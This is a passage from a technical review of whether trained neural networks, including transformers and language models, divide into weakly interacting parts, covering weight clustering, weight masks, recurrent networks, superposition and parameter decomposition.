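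In the pruned networks, the penalty raised the error rate from 6.6% to 10.4%, though Filan and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small. Without pruning, the penalty did not reduce accuracy, but it left the networks less clustered than copies with shuffled weights.

The clustered start worked better and barely reduced accuracy. This suggests that gradient descent largely preserves weakly linked groups that are present at the start, even though it seldom creates them. However, the clustered start hardly helped small convolutional networks.

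Golechha and colleagues, whose training penalty discourages interaction between clusters, used a simpler score, the share of a layer's squared weight that lies inside clusters. An arbitrary division into *k* equal clusters scores 1/k. In a classifier trained normally on CIFAR-10, spectral clustering with two clusters scored about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. With the penalty, they could impose almost any division. When they assigned neighbouring units to equal-sized clusters before training, a small transformer still learned modular addition completely, with every component fully clustered.

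Training for clusters also made circuits smaller. For each class of image, Golechha and colleagues repeatedly removed links that contributed nothing to recognising it and counted the remaining weights. Circuits in the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had on average 61% more weights than those in the clustered one. By their count, the clustering penalty could have removed at most 0.4% of the network's weights directly, so they attribute the difference to a reorganisation of the circuits. A simpler possible explanation is that when the penalty cuts a unit off from a class, all of the unit's incoming weights drop out of that class's circuit, and each unit in the first fully connected layer has 4,096 of them.

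Golechha and colleagues conclude that performance did not fall overall in the cases they examined, but their clustered version of the language model Gemma did worse on chemistry questions than the ordinary version. They also score each layer's weights separately, so a high score in every layer does not guarantee that the clusters match up across layers to form modules that run through the network.

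### Transformers

No published study appears to have compared the n-cut of a whole transformer with that of its shuffled copies. The closest measurement is by Golechha and colleagues, who applied their own score to Pythia-70m, a small language model:

| Clusters | Chance | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
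| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

With four or eight clusters, the ordinary model was no more clustered than it would be under an arbitrary division. This may be partly due to the method. The algorithm groups a layer's input units and output units in separate runs, and its published form has no step to pair each input group with the right output group. Without that step, even a perfectly clustered layer could score at chance.

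Individual weights are less informative in a transformer because its parts communicate through the residual stream, a shared list of numbers that every attention head and neuron reads from and adds its output to. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, therefore scored each pair of components by how much the directions the earlier one writes to overlap with those the later one reads from. The method uses only the weights, and the overlap expected by chance is known exactly.

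In an untrained network the size of GPT-2 small (144 heads), only about 4% of head pairs had links significantly stronger or weaker than chance. In the trained model, for one of the three ways a head can read another's output, 55% of pairs had links significantly stronger than chance and 34% had significantly weaker ones. A nearly decomposable system needs weaker links than chance between its groups. In Pythia models, the weak links appeared later than the strong ones, mostly after the first 1,000 steps, so training does produce them. But Wang did not test whether the weak links lie between groups and the strong ones within them.

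Wang then kept the strongest 1,051 of 28,512 possible links between heads and divided the resulting graph into five communities. Its modularity, the score Q from the experiments on wiring cost, was only 0.283. If each community's share of the links is proportional to its number of heads, about half of the link strength crosses between communities, even after 96% of possible links have been discarded. Wang gives no shuffled baseline, but by a standard approximation, the best division of a random graph with as many nodes and links would score about 0.27 or 0.28. The score is therefore not evidence of clustering. The communities are not arbitrary, however, because disabling one of them destroyed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy repeated text, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets of heads matched by layer.

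Wang found 140,927 pairs of neurons with an overlap of at least 0.2, where 14 would be expected by chance. But most of the 623 million pairs overlap by only about 0.03, as two random directions would. The strong pairs contribute less than 1% of the total overlap, which is roughly 18 million. An n-cut over all the neurons would therefore be close to that of a structureless graph. The weak overlaps matter if their effects add up rather than cancel, which cannot be determined from absolute values.

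Other recent work reports communities on weaker evidence. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) finds that the weights of a new type of language model, which is not a standard transformer, develop positive modularity during training, but even a random graph has positive modularity when divided in the best way. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen models, interactions between heads that preserve information form more clearly separated clusters than interactions that combine it.

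In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) studied three language models with billions of weights and grouped the residual stream's coordinates into communities by how their activities correlate. In every layer of an untrained version of one model, OLMo 3 7B, these communities explained more of how the layer responds to small changes than random groups of the same sizes did, and the effect was larger than in any of the trained models. Such communities can therefore come from the architecture alone, so a convincing test of a transformer would need an untrained copy as a control as well as shuffled weights.

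## Whether trained networks use separate parts for separate tasks

In a function-based test, researchers find the weights or units that a network uses for one task, remove them, and measure the effect on its other tasks. Weight clustering uses only the network's connections, and the two methods can give different results for the same network.

The graph of the mixed linear network with two hidden units, for example, does not cluster well. But the four weights on the paths from x₁ to y₁ can compute y₁ exactly, and the other four can compute y₂ exactly. The two tasks use the same hidden units but different weights. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, therefore tested individual weights, arguing that units can be mere "wires" for transmitting information.

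### Learned weight masks

Csordás and colleagues trained a network on its whole task, froze the weights, and gave each weight an adjustable probability of being kept, starting at 0.9. At each step, they drew a random mask that set some weights to zero, ran the network on examples of one subtask, and adjusted the probabilities by gradient descent. A small penalty for keeping weights removed those the subtask did not need. The final mask kept every weight whose probability was above one half. Masks could only keep or remove a weight, because rescaling weights might have changed what the network computes.

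If a subtask has its own weights, a network with only those weights should be able to do that subtask and no other. Removing only those weights, as Csordás and colleagues did by inverting the mask, should leave the network unable to do that subtask but still able to do the others.

The experiments used two pairs of tasks, all with arithmetic modulo 100. In the first pair, the network added or multiplied two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. In the second, it computed a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The experiments tested a feedforward network, which passes signals through its layers once, and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that feeds its activations back into itself.

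| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on that job | Accuracy on the other job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | addition | 13% | 69% (multiplication) |
| Feedforward | multiplication | 17% | 20% (addition) |
| LSTM | addition | 2% | 6% (multiplication) |
| LSTM | multiplication | 2% | 1% (addition) |
| Feedforward | first sum | 20% | 94% (second sum) |
| Feedforward | second sum | 21% | 92% (first sum) |
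| LSTM | first sum | 2% | 100% (second sum) |
| LSTM | second sum | 2% | 99% (first sum) |

Addition and multiplication were only partly separate. With only the weights in one operation's mask, the network scored 100% on that operation and at most 3% on the other, but removing those weights usually ruined its performance on both. The two masks shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between. A small overlap is poor evidence of separation here, because multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if multiplication used every weight that addition used, the shared weights would make up only 26% of all the weights in use. Csordás and colleagues therefore relied mainly on accuracy.

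The network used almost completely separate weights for the two sums, although one adder could have computed both. To check that masks can detect sharing, Csordás and colleagues copied the input and output weights of one sum to the other, so that the hidden layers processed both sums identically. The masks then overlapped almost perfectly.

They concluded that sharing depends more on where signals enter and leave the network than on whether the jobs are similar. To reuse one adder, the network would have to route different inputs to it, and they suggest that this is hard to learn because the same weights must both route and transform the signals. Another possible reason is that a shared adder would probably not learn much faster than separate ones. In the races between pathways, shared pathways won when many combinations of inputs and outputs needed the same mapping, but here each pair of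 numbers has only one output.

Two independent adders are a very decomposable system, so the lack of reuse doesn't count against Simon, though it does count against the hope that networks learn a skill once and use it wherever they need it. Csordás and colleagues found the same lack of reuse when they trained a network on one scrambled version of the handwritten digits after another. The network could have learned a new first layer to unscramble each version and reused the later layers, but fewer than 20% of the weights were shared until it ran out of free ones.

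Another limitation of masks is that each finds one set of weights that is enough for a job, though other sets may also be enough. When Csordás and colleagues removed the weights for one sum from only the hidden layers, the network still did both sums with about 90% accuracy, apparently because the hidden layers contained spare subnetworks.

They also tested networks on SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into actions. They trained the networks on all the commands, then trained masks on a subset in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The masked networks failed on combinations with "jump", and the mask had removed almost half of the LSTM's output weights for that action. Csordás and colleagues infer that the networks had learned patterns instead of rules. But a network with a general rule for "twice" would still need weights that connect "jump" to the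 rule. No example in the subset uses those weights, so the mask might remove them from that network too.

In image classifiers, some weights served one class almost exclusively. Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes but kept the output weights for the missing class. Accuracy on that class fell by 40 to 60% in a small network and by almost 100% in ResNet-110, with little effect on the other classes. When the missing class was "airplane", the small network misclassified airplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds.

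### Separate parts within one task

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, looked for separate parts within a single task. In one version, the network saw four pictures of two shapes each. In three, one shape was inside the other and touching it, and the network had to find the fourth, which broke this pattern. It could learn "inside" and "touching" as separate rules, or learn a single template for the two together. Other versions used the number of shapes as a rule, or asked for the odd one out among four sentences, with rules such as having a singular subject and a singular verb.

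Lepori and colleagues trained a mask for each rule and compared accuracy on examples that broke only that rule with accuracy on examples that broke only the other. They tested two image networks and a small language model, BERT-Small, in 16 combinations of network, task and rule. In all 16, the masked network did significantly better on the rule its mask was trained for. After they removed the weights the mask had selected, the difference in accuracy between the two rules was significant in eight of the 16.

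A control experiment shows that the removal test is the more informative of the two. Lepori and colleagues applied the same method to networks with random weights and still found masks that computed one rule and not the other. But removing the weights those masks selected did not produce the pattern expected of separate parts. In one random image network, removing them reduced accuracy on every task to chance.

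Their method also favoured separation. For each network and rule, they tried up to 24 combinations of mask-training settings and kept the one that gave the largest difference after removal on a validation set. The results therefore show how separate the parts can look under favourable settings rather than how separate they typically are. The control was also less demanding because the random networks used the settings chosen for the trained ones.

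One of their interpretations does not fit their figures. When ResNet50 had to combine "touching" with the number of shapes, they concluded that a small modular subnetwork handled "touching" and that the number rule was more spread out. Removing the "touching" weights did affect the two rules differently, but in two of the three networks the "touching" subnetwork contained 31% to 42% of the weights they masked, while the number subnetwork contained at most 2.5%.

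The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found some separation between functions, but only Csordás and colleagues tested whether a network reuses one part for the same function in several places. Lepori and colleagues point out that the SCAN experiment looked for weights needed by certain groups of examples, not for a subroutine such as "repeat". The studies also used different standards for separation. When Csordás and colleagues removed the weights for addition from the feedforward network, its accuracy was 13% on addition and 69% on multiplication. Lepori and colleagues would score this as a 56-point difference in favour of separation, but accuracy on multiplication had still fallen by almost a third. If the links between the parts were weak in Simon's sense, that loss would be small.

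In the language model, the parts were more consistently separate when training started from weights already trained on text. Lepori and colleagues found no such benefit for images.

### What units respond to and what they influence

Researchers can also group units by function without naming any task in advance. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) did this with upstream and downstream measures of similarity. Upstream measures treat two units as similar if they respond similarly to the inputs, while downstream measures do so if changes in the units' activity have similar effects on the output or jointly affect the loss. One downstream measure used the Hessian of the loss with respect to activities, which indicates how much one unit's effect on the loss depends on another unit's activity. This is close to Simon's idea of interaction.

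One study trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, discarded 21 that performed poorly, and divided each hidden layer into clusters of similar units. It used eight measures of similarity, some based on how units respond to inputs (upstream) and others on how units affect outputs (downstream). Measures of the same kind usually produced similar clusters, but the upstream and downstream clusters had little in common. They also differed in untrained networks, and training reduced the difference only slightly.

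A small example shows how this can happen. Let four hidden units be

h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₁, h₃ = x₂ and h₄ = x₂,

and let the outputs be y₁ = h₁ + h₃ and y₂ = h₂ + h₄. If x₁ and x₂ are independent, grouping units by response puts h₁ with h₂ and h₃ with h₄. Grouping them by influence puts h₁ with h₃ and h₂ with h₄. Both groupings describe the network correctly. The layer lies between inputs that arrive separately and outputs that combine them, so the same units have to be sorted one way for the inputs and another way for the outputs. In a digit classifier, a unit may respond to a stroke that several digits share, and the strokes do not divide into groups as the digits do.

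The networks in this study had only one task, and Lange and colleagues note that it is not obvious whether recognising digits has a meaningful modular solution. If a task's inputs and outputs divide in the same way, as in the task with four separate curves, the two groupings can match.

Lange and colleagues predicted that dropout would reduce clustering, but it increased clustering more than any other method they tried. The number of clusters hardly changed, so they concluded that dropout had made the units within each cluster behave almost identically. A higher modularity score can thus come from redundancy instead of a clearer division of labour.

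### Recurrent networks

The state of a recurrent network changes over time according to a rule of the form

h(t + 1) = f(W·h(t) + input),

where h is the list of activations, W the recurrent weights and f the activation function. Simon's short run and long run are literal here. If f were linear and the input constant, W would play the role of the matrix in the Simon–Ando theorem.

Yang, Joglekar and colleagues trained single recurrent networks on 20 tasks that require abilities such as working memory and decision making (*Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, 2019). They measured how much each unit's activity varied during each task and grouped units with similar patterns of variation across tasks. The units formed clusters specialised for different cognitive processes, and switching off a cluster impaired some tasks more than others.

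Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, examined what such clusters compute. A dynamical motif is a recurring pattern of activity that performs one kind of computation, such as an attractor, which is a state or set of states towards which the network moves. Tasks that required remembering an angle all used the same ring attractor, a circle of resting states in which each point stands for one angle. When activities could not be negative, clusters of units implemented the motifs, and switching off a cluster impaired the tasks that depended on it. Requiring non-negative activities also put the mixed code at a greater disadvantage in the earlier example with noise.

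Unlike the networks that computed two sums, these networks reused parts. Csordás and colleagues' explanation could account for the difference, because the tasks in the multitask networks largely share inputs and outputs. The separate parts correspond to computations rather than whole tasks, so two tasks can share a motif and differ in everything else.

Even if clusters do different jobs, they may not settle separately or affect one another only through aggregates. To test Simon's propositions directly, researchers would choose the groups using one set of trials and test them on others. For the short run, they would hold the signals between groups at their starting values and let each group run by itself. If the first proposition holds, each group should settle before its state differs much from its state in the intact network.

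To test the long-run prediction, an experimenter would let the groups settle, then replace one group's state with a state it had in another trial, with the same aggregate but different details. If the network is nearly decomposable, the other groups should continue as before, whereas a replacement with a different aggregate should change their behavior. Random groups of the same size and groups in an untrained network would serve as controls.

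The aggregate can be something other than an average. For a ring attractor, it would be the angle, because the attractor can hold any angle. The coupling may also change from task to task, since units that are silent during a task send no signal to other units. The propositions could therefore hold for one task and fail for another in the same network.

Neither study ran such a test, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. Their experiments showed which tasks depend on which units by switching off clusters, but did not measure how fast each cluster settles or how much detail passes between clusters.

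### Networks whose wiring is divided in advance

If weak links between parts of a network led the parts to take on separate functions, a designer could separate functions by dividing the wiring. Béna and Goodman (2021) tested this in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* with two recurrent subnetworks of 100 units each. Each subnetwork was fully connected internally, and a fraction *p* of the 10,000 possible links in each direction connected the two.

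Each subnetwork received one handwritten digit. The whole network had to output one of the digits if both were even or both odd, and the other digit otherwise. The subnetworks had to communicate, but only about whether their digits were odd or even. Three measures tested whether each subnetwork had specialised in its own digit. The first retrained a small output layer to read either digit from a subnetwork, the second trained weight masks for each digit, and the third compared a subnetwork's activity across trials in which one digit stayed the same.

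All three measures rose as the links between the subnetworks became fewer, but two began to rise only when *p* fell below about 0.01, or 100 links in each direction. The third, the mask measure, rose substantially only below about 0.11. Wiring can therefore look clearly divided when function is not. Béna and Goodman found that a network with *p* = 0.18 can have little or no specialisation, although only about 15% of a unit's links lead to the other subnetwork and the modularity score Q is 0.35, out of a maximum of 0.5.

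With *p* = 0.01, about 1% of a unit's links lead to the other subnetwork, a smaller share than in Simon's building and far smaller than in the pruned image classifiers. The comparison is rough because it counts links instead of adding up their strengths, and training could strengthen the few links between subnetworks. The training method also dropped links whose strength fell to zero and tried others at random, so it could find useful ones.

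The subnetworks also had little to send. The identity of a digit takes just over three bits, and whether it is odd or even takes one. A hundred links that carry numbers over five time steps can easily carry both. For Simon's second proposition to hold, each subnetwork should send only whether the digit is odd or even. Sparse wiring encourages this only when sending more becomes difficult.

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), by the same researchers, reports that dividing a network's wiring into subnetworks does not guarantee that they specialise. Specialisation emerged only when features of the environment could be meaningfully separated, and mainly when the network's resources were tight. These findings were similar across several architectures. Specialisation also changed over time, depending on when and how much information passed between the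 subnetworks. A single specialisation score for a network could therefore miss a division of labour that exists during only part of a trial.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023) reached a related conclusion mathematically in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*. They analysed learning in linear modules designed to be combined in new ways. The architecture guarantees that the modules can be combined, but whether each one specialises in a useful part of the task also depends on the structure of the data.

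### Language models

Work on language models supports the finding that networks separate some functions. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied a method that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas to 18 models. Switching off the units it identified severely impaired the models' performance on language tasks, while switching off random units did not. Only some of the models had units specialised for reasoning or social tasks.

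The lack of reuse is not a general rule. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a transformer on ten string-editing operations and identified the circuit responsible for each. Circuits for similar operations overlapped and could partly substitute for one another, and combining circuits produced more complex abilities. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of the same internal features for addition in plain arithmetic and in other settings, such as calculating a journal's year of publication from its volume number.

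These results fit Csordás and colleagues' own explanation. A language model receives every task as text and answers in text, so its tasks share inputs and outputs, the same condition under which the arithmetic networks shared weights. The study's finding of little reuse may therefore apply mainly to networks that receive similar problems through separate inputs. *Position* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2026), which argues for generating network weights directly, overlooks this finding and cites the study as evidence that networks break down into circuits for reusable functions.

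Even a clean removal test would not settle how strongly the parts of a language model interact. Switching off a group of units shows whether a skill depends on it, but another group may be able to take over, as the spare subnetworks did in the network that computed two sums. Detecting this requires switching off each group alone and then both together. If the loss rises by 0.2 for one group and 0.3 for the other, a rise of 0.5 for both suggests that they act independently. A rise of 1.5 would mean that each group had compensated when the other was off, so the two would be strongly coupled.

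## Overlapping features and the choice of parts

The measurements of clusters, masks and layers all depend on how someone divided the network. Choosing the parts that affect one another least would remove that dependence, but a linear system with symmetric links can always be divided into parts that do not affect one another at all. Finding such parts therefore reveals nothing about the system.

### Independent parts that come free

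The four cubicles in a row, which form rooms A and B, have these eigenvectors, to a close approximation:

| Temperature pattern in cubicles 1 to 4 | Rate of decay |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0.00995 |
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | 2 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2.01 |

Each pattern fades at its own rate, regardless of the others. If we call the patterns the parts of the building, it has four parts that do not interact. These parts are not rooms, because each pattern covers every cubicle in the building.

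Even a building without rooms has temperature patterns that do not affect one another. If each of four cubicles exchanges heat at rate 1 with the other three, the uniform pattern lasts and three patterns of differences decay at rate 4. The Hessian of any network, trained or not, also has such patterns. A claim that parts interact weakly is therefore informative only if something other than weak interaction determines the parts, or if some rule limits which parts are allowed.

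In Simon's building, the walls define the parts, because they stay in place whatever the temperatures. Without walls, other constraints could still favour rooms over eigenvectors as the parts. One is that each event should involve few parts. A heater in cubicle 1 warms only one room at first, but it activates all four eigenvectors equally. Another is that small changes to the system should not change the parts. If the exchange rate between cubicles 1 and 2 rises from 1 to 1.1, the rooms stay the same, but the last two eigenvectors become approximately (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), each almost confined to one room.

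Both constraints carry over to neural networks. Researchers can count how many parts the network needs for one input, and they can change the network and check whether the proposed parts still explain its behavior. The second test matters because data alone may not determine which parts to choose. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two internal representations can be equivalent on the observed data but differ under intervention.

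A stricter rule would assign each unit to exactly one part, as the n-cut does. This would exclude eigenvectors, but also the overlapping features in which language models seem to store much of their information.

### Superposition as a very large number of weak links

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as being in French. Networks often represent a feature as a direction, a particular combination of activations across many units, rather than with a single unit. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions, provided that few features are active at once. The directions cannot all be perpendicular in that case, so some of them overlap.

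Let the directions d₁, d₂, … all have length 1, and let f<sub>i</sub> be the strength of feature *i*. The activations are the sum of f<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>. To read feature *j*, a later unit projects the activations onto d<sub>j</sub> and gets

f<sub>j</sub> + Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> f<sub>i</sub>(d<sub>i</sub>·d<sub>j</sub>).

The interference from the other features is the sum of their overlaps with the feature being read, each multiplied by that feature's strength. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by 1/√1000, or about 0.03. Suppose 100 features are active with strength 1. Their overlaps partly cancel because about half are positive and half negative, which leaves noise of about √(100/1000), or 0.3, against a signal of 1. The space has room for many directions with small overlaps, since one could draw about 100,000 at random before expecting a single pair to overlap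 by more than 0.2.

Whether this is near decomposability depends on how one adds up the links. One by one they are weak, at 0.03 against a signal of 1, close to the 2 against 100 in Simon's building. By Courtois's total coupling they are enormous, since the overlaps of one feature with 100,000 others add up to about 2,500 in absolute value. In practice, though, only the active features interfere. Suppose a later unit treats a feature as present whenever its reading exceeds 0.5:

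| Features active | Typical noise | Absent features read as present, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 5,700 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 31,000 |

When ten features are active, the parts are practically independent. When 100 are active, random directions and a simple threshold no longer work for so many features, though a trained network can do better by separating the features that often occur together. The same weights can therefore be nearly decomposable on one input but not on another.

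Superposition fits Simon's second proposition less well. In his building example, a room's temperature depends on the average temperature next door, not on the temperatures of individual cubicles. The noise that reaches a feature depends on exactly which other features are active, and only its typical size depends on an aggregate, the number of active features. However, a threshold can remove small noise at each layer before it builds up, whereas heat leaking between rooms eventually brings the whole building to one temperature.

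### Two networks that draw the same skull

This interference comes from storing a great deal in little space. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that ordinary training tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation", and they think superposition is probably a consequence of it. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept, such as adding numbers, with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if mechanisms that should be independent influence one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each regularity appears once and independent things stay separate.

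Of fracture and entanglement, only entanglement concerns Simon's condition, because a nearly decomposable network would lack it. Two redundant adders that never interact are fractured, but they are perfectly decomposable, like the separate adders that Csordás and colleagues found.

The evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Because the positions form a grid, the activity of any hidden unit over all possible inputs also forms a picture. Kumar and colleagues took some of these networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing parents from 15 candidates at a time. An evolutionary algorithm altered the weights of the chosen networks and occasionally added units and links, and one line of breeding produced an image of a skull.

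Researchers rewrote an evolved network that draws a skull as an equivalent layered network, then trained the same architecture from random weights by stochastic gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two pictures look identical, but the networks' hidden units differ greatly. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and distinct units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the units show irregular patches, and symmetry is missing from all 12 layers before the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained network distorts the whole picture.

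Kumar and colleagues chose the examples that made each network look best, and published the results for every weight. They also considered an objection similar to the one about eigenvectors, that the trained network might look tidy if its hidden units were rotated. They argue that the patches are too disordered for that, and they ran a test that does not depend on the choice of axes. When they moved the weights in random directions, the evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways and the trained one did not.

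That answers the objection for this pair of networks, but it does not show that gradient descent is the cause. Woolley and Stanley (2011) ran the same evolutionary algorithm with a Picbreeder image as a fixed target and no human breeders, and it produced networks with many more units and links than the originals. Kumar and colleagues therefore suspect the single fixed objective more than the algorithm. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like skulls, whereas gradient descent optimized for the final picture from the start. The breeders may also have favoured networks in which small changes gave attractive results, which would have selected for evolvability in a way that no loss function did.

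A single picture is also very little training data. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on many skulls might learn that skulls are symmetric, but they leave the experiment to future work.

Their evidence about language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests separate mechanisms for counting, but a single mechanism given poor inputs in one case would produce the same errors, and GPT-4 did not make them. They also cite the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues, in which the model added 36 and 59 partly by using a rule about approximate sizes, but the same study found that the model reuses addition features.

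### Tests by retraining on half of the input

If one weight controls a whole regularity, training on part of the input should coherently change the network's output on the rest. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this on the function y = |x|. They built one network by hand from max(0, x) + max(0, −x) and trained others from scratch. They fine-tuned each network on positive inputs only, first towards a slope of 0.25 and then back to 1, for 20 rounds, and measured the error on negative inputs. The hand-built network forgot much less than the trained ones.

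A cut-down version with three weights shows why. Let the output be

k·(max(0, ax) + max(0, −bx)),

with all three weights at 1. The slope on the right is ka, and the line on the left rises at kb. Training on the right side until its slope is 0.25 lowers *k* and *a* together to 0.5 and leaves *b* alone, so the left slope falls to 0.5 although no example came from that side. Training back to a slope of 1 returns *k* and *a* to 1, and the left side is as it was before.

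A network with two unconnected halves would pass this test perfectly, because training on the right could not affect the left. The test therefore detects entanglement but not fracture, which makes it more useful for Simon's question than for the original hypothesis. By this measure, the networks trained from scratch were entangled.

The protection failed when the change of slope came in one large step, and restoring it took about five intermediate targets. It also failed when the new target was a saw-tooth wave, which is unrelated to the symmetry built into the network. Ordinary networks forgot much less when the new target only rescaled the output, since any network can do that by changing its last layer of weights.

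Lehman and Stanley found the same contrast with Picbreeder's skull, butterfly and apple over 30 rounds of fine-tuning, and it again vanished when the target was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull. Most of their other targets came from changing a single weight of the evolved network, which favours that network. The evolved network also had an advantage on two targets made by an image-editing model, though the generated targets did not all work equally well.

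One control experiment added spare units to every layer of the evolved networks, with outgoing weights so close to zero that the pictures did not change. In every task, forgetting increased with each addition of units. The tidy mechanism was still present at the start of training, and a small change to it would still have met the target. But gradient descent adjusts every weight with a nonzero gradient, and it brought the spare units into use regardless of the existing structure.

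An added training objective can push the network in the other direction. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the hidden activity of the first, and rewarded the first for being easy to compress. When they trained a network this way to draw the butterfly, its hidden units better reflected the butterfly's symmetry. In a transformer learning division modulo 97, the method shortened the delay before the model succeeded on new examples about twelvefold compared with weight decay alone, counting only the transformer's own training steps. Regular activity doesn't imply weak coupling, however, because units with simple, symmetric responses could still depend on one another as strongly as any others.

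### Looking for parts in the weights

There are infinitely many ways to write a list of weights as a sum of parts, just as 5 is 2 + 3 or 1 + 4. Parameter decomposition uses constraints to try to narrow the choice. The parts must add up to the network's weights, each part should be simple, and each input should need as few parts as possible. Removing any combination of the parts an input doesn't need must also leave the output unchanged.

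Under the last requirement, two parts that cancel each other both count as necessary. If they add +1 and −1 to an output on some input, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. Without this requirement, a method could produce many narrow parts, each fitted to a few inputs, and count all but one as unused on each input. When partial removal is allowed, some of the supposedly unused parts stay active and the output is wrong.

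Two methods from 2025 split a network's weights into parts. Attribution-based parameter decomposition makes each part as large as the entire network, which takes a lot of memory. Stochastic parameter decomposition uses rank-one matrices, each of which reads one direction of a layer's input and writes one direction of its output. It tests the parts by removing unneeded ones in random amounts. In 2026 Braun and colleagues extended the stochastic method to an entire small language model with four layers and 67 million weights.

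They call the rank-one pieces subcomponents. A second neural network estimates the importance *g* of each subcomponent at each position in a text, from 0 to 1. The test then multiplies each subcomponent by a strength between *g* and 1, so one with *g* = 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1, while one with *g* = 1 must stay fully on. The method chooses some strengths at random and uses gradient ascent to search for those that harm the output most. Training the decomposition reduces this harm, the total importance and the part of the weights that the subcomponents leave out. It also penalises subcomponents that are important very often.

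A matrix may have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. This also distinguishes the method from the singular value decomposition, which splits any weight matrix into perpendicular pieces regardless of what later layers do with them.

The decomposition covered 24 weight matrices and used 9,972 of the 38,912 available subcomponents. On average, 205 of those in use, or 2.1%, were important at any one position. When Braun and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000 by a somewhat stricter count. With transcoders, an alternative method that imitates each layer's activity, the number in use grew almost as fast as the number available. The stable count is some evidence that the parts reflect the network rather than the analyst's settings, although every run used the same objective.

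| What is switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones fully, the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with any importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column gives the share of the original training computation the model had used when it reached the same loss. At a loss of 2.94, the 205 subcomponents perform only as well as the model did early in its training, even though 2.94 seems close to 2.71. They may leave out small effects that many other subcomponents share.

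A deliberate search for harmful combinations gives similar results. To quantify the damage, Braun and colleagues used the KL divergence, which measures how far the predictions move from the original ones. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320, compared with 67 for a model with all its weight matrices set to zero. So nearly 9,800 subcomponents that hardly matter singly or in random mixtures can together severely damage the output. If each had an equal effect of random sign, the effects would typically add up to about 99 times one of them, while an adversary who chose the signs could reach 9,800 times. The coupling is therefore weak, as near decomposability requires, only as long as the small effects do not push in the same direction. Braun and colleagues note that complete robustness might not even be desirable.

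### How the subcomponents interact

In an attention layer, each head compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens to determine how much to attend to each. The decomposition splits the query and key matrices into subcomponents, so every attention score is a sum of contributions from pairs of one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent. The second attention layer had 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use, giving 720 pairs.

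Some of these pairs interact only on certain inputs. One query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It is usually unimportant after "she" or "they" but important after "it" or "there", because it interacts strongly with two key subcomponents that respond to those words. Its links to them are always present in the weights but carry a signal only when both ends are active. A graph of the weights alone would show these links as strong on every input.

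Another query subcomponent was important at 97% of positions. It worked with an almost equally active key subcomponent to make several heads attend to recent tokens. Switching off the query subcomponent sharply reduced that attention in all of them, while switching off any other query subcomponent made no noticeable difference. The same query subcomponent also worked with a third key subcomponent to direct attention to earlier punctuation. Most of the layer's attention scores involved one of the subcomponents that are nearly always active. A subcomponent used this widely does not belong to any one weakly linked group. Simon had to treat household consumption as a similar exception in his nearly decomposable economy.

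The parts also do not match the attention heads. Most of the query and key subcomponents in this layer had weight in every head, and none was confined to a single head. Dividing a transformer into heads, as Wang did when searching for communities, may therefore split mechanisms and create strong links between the resulting pieces.

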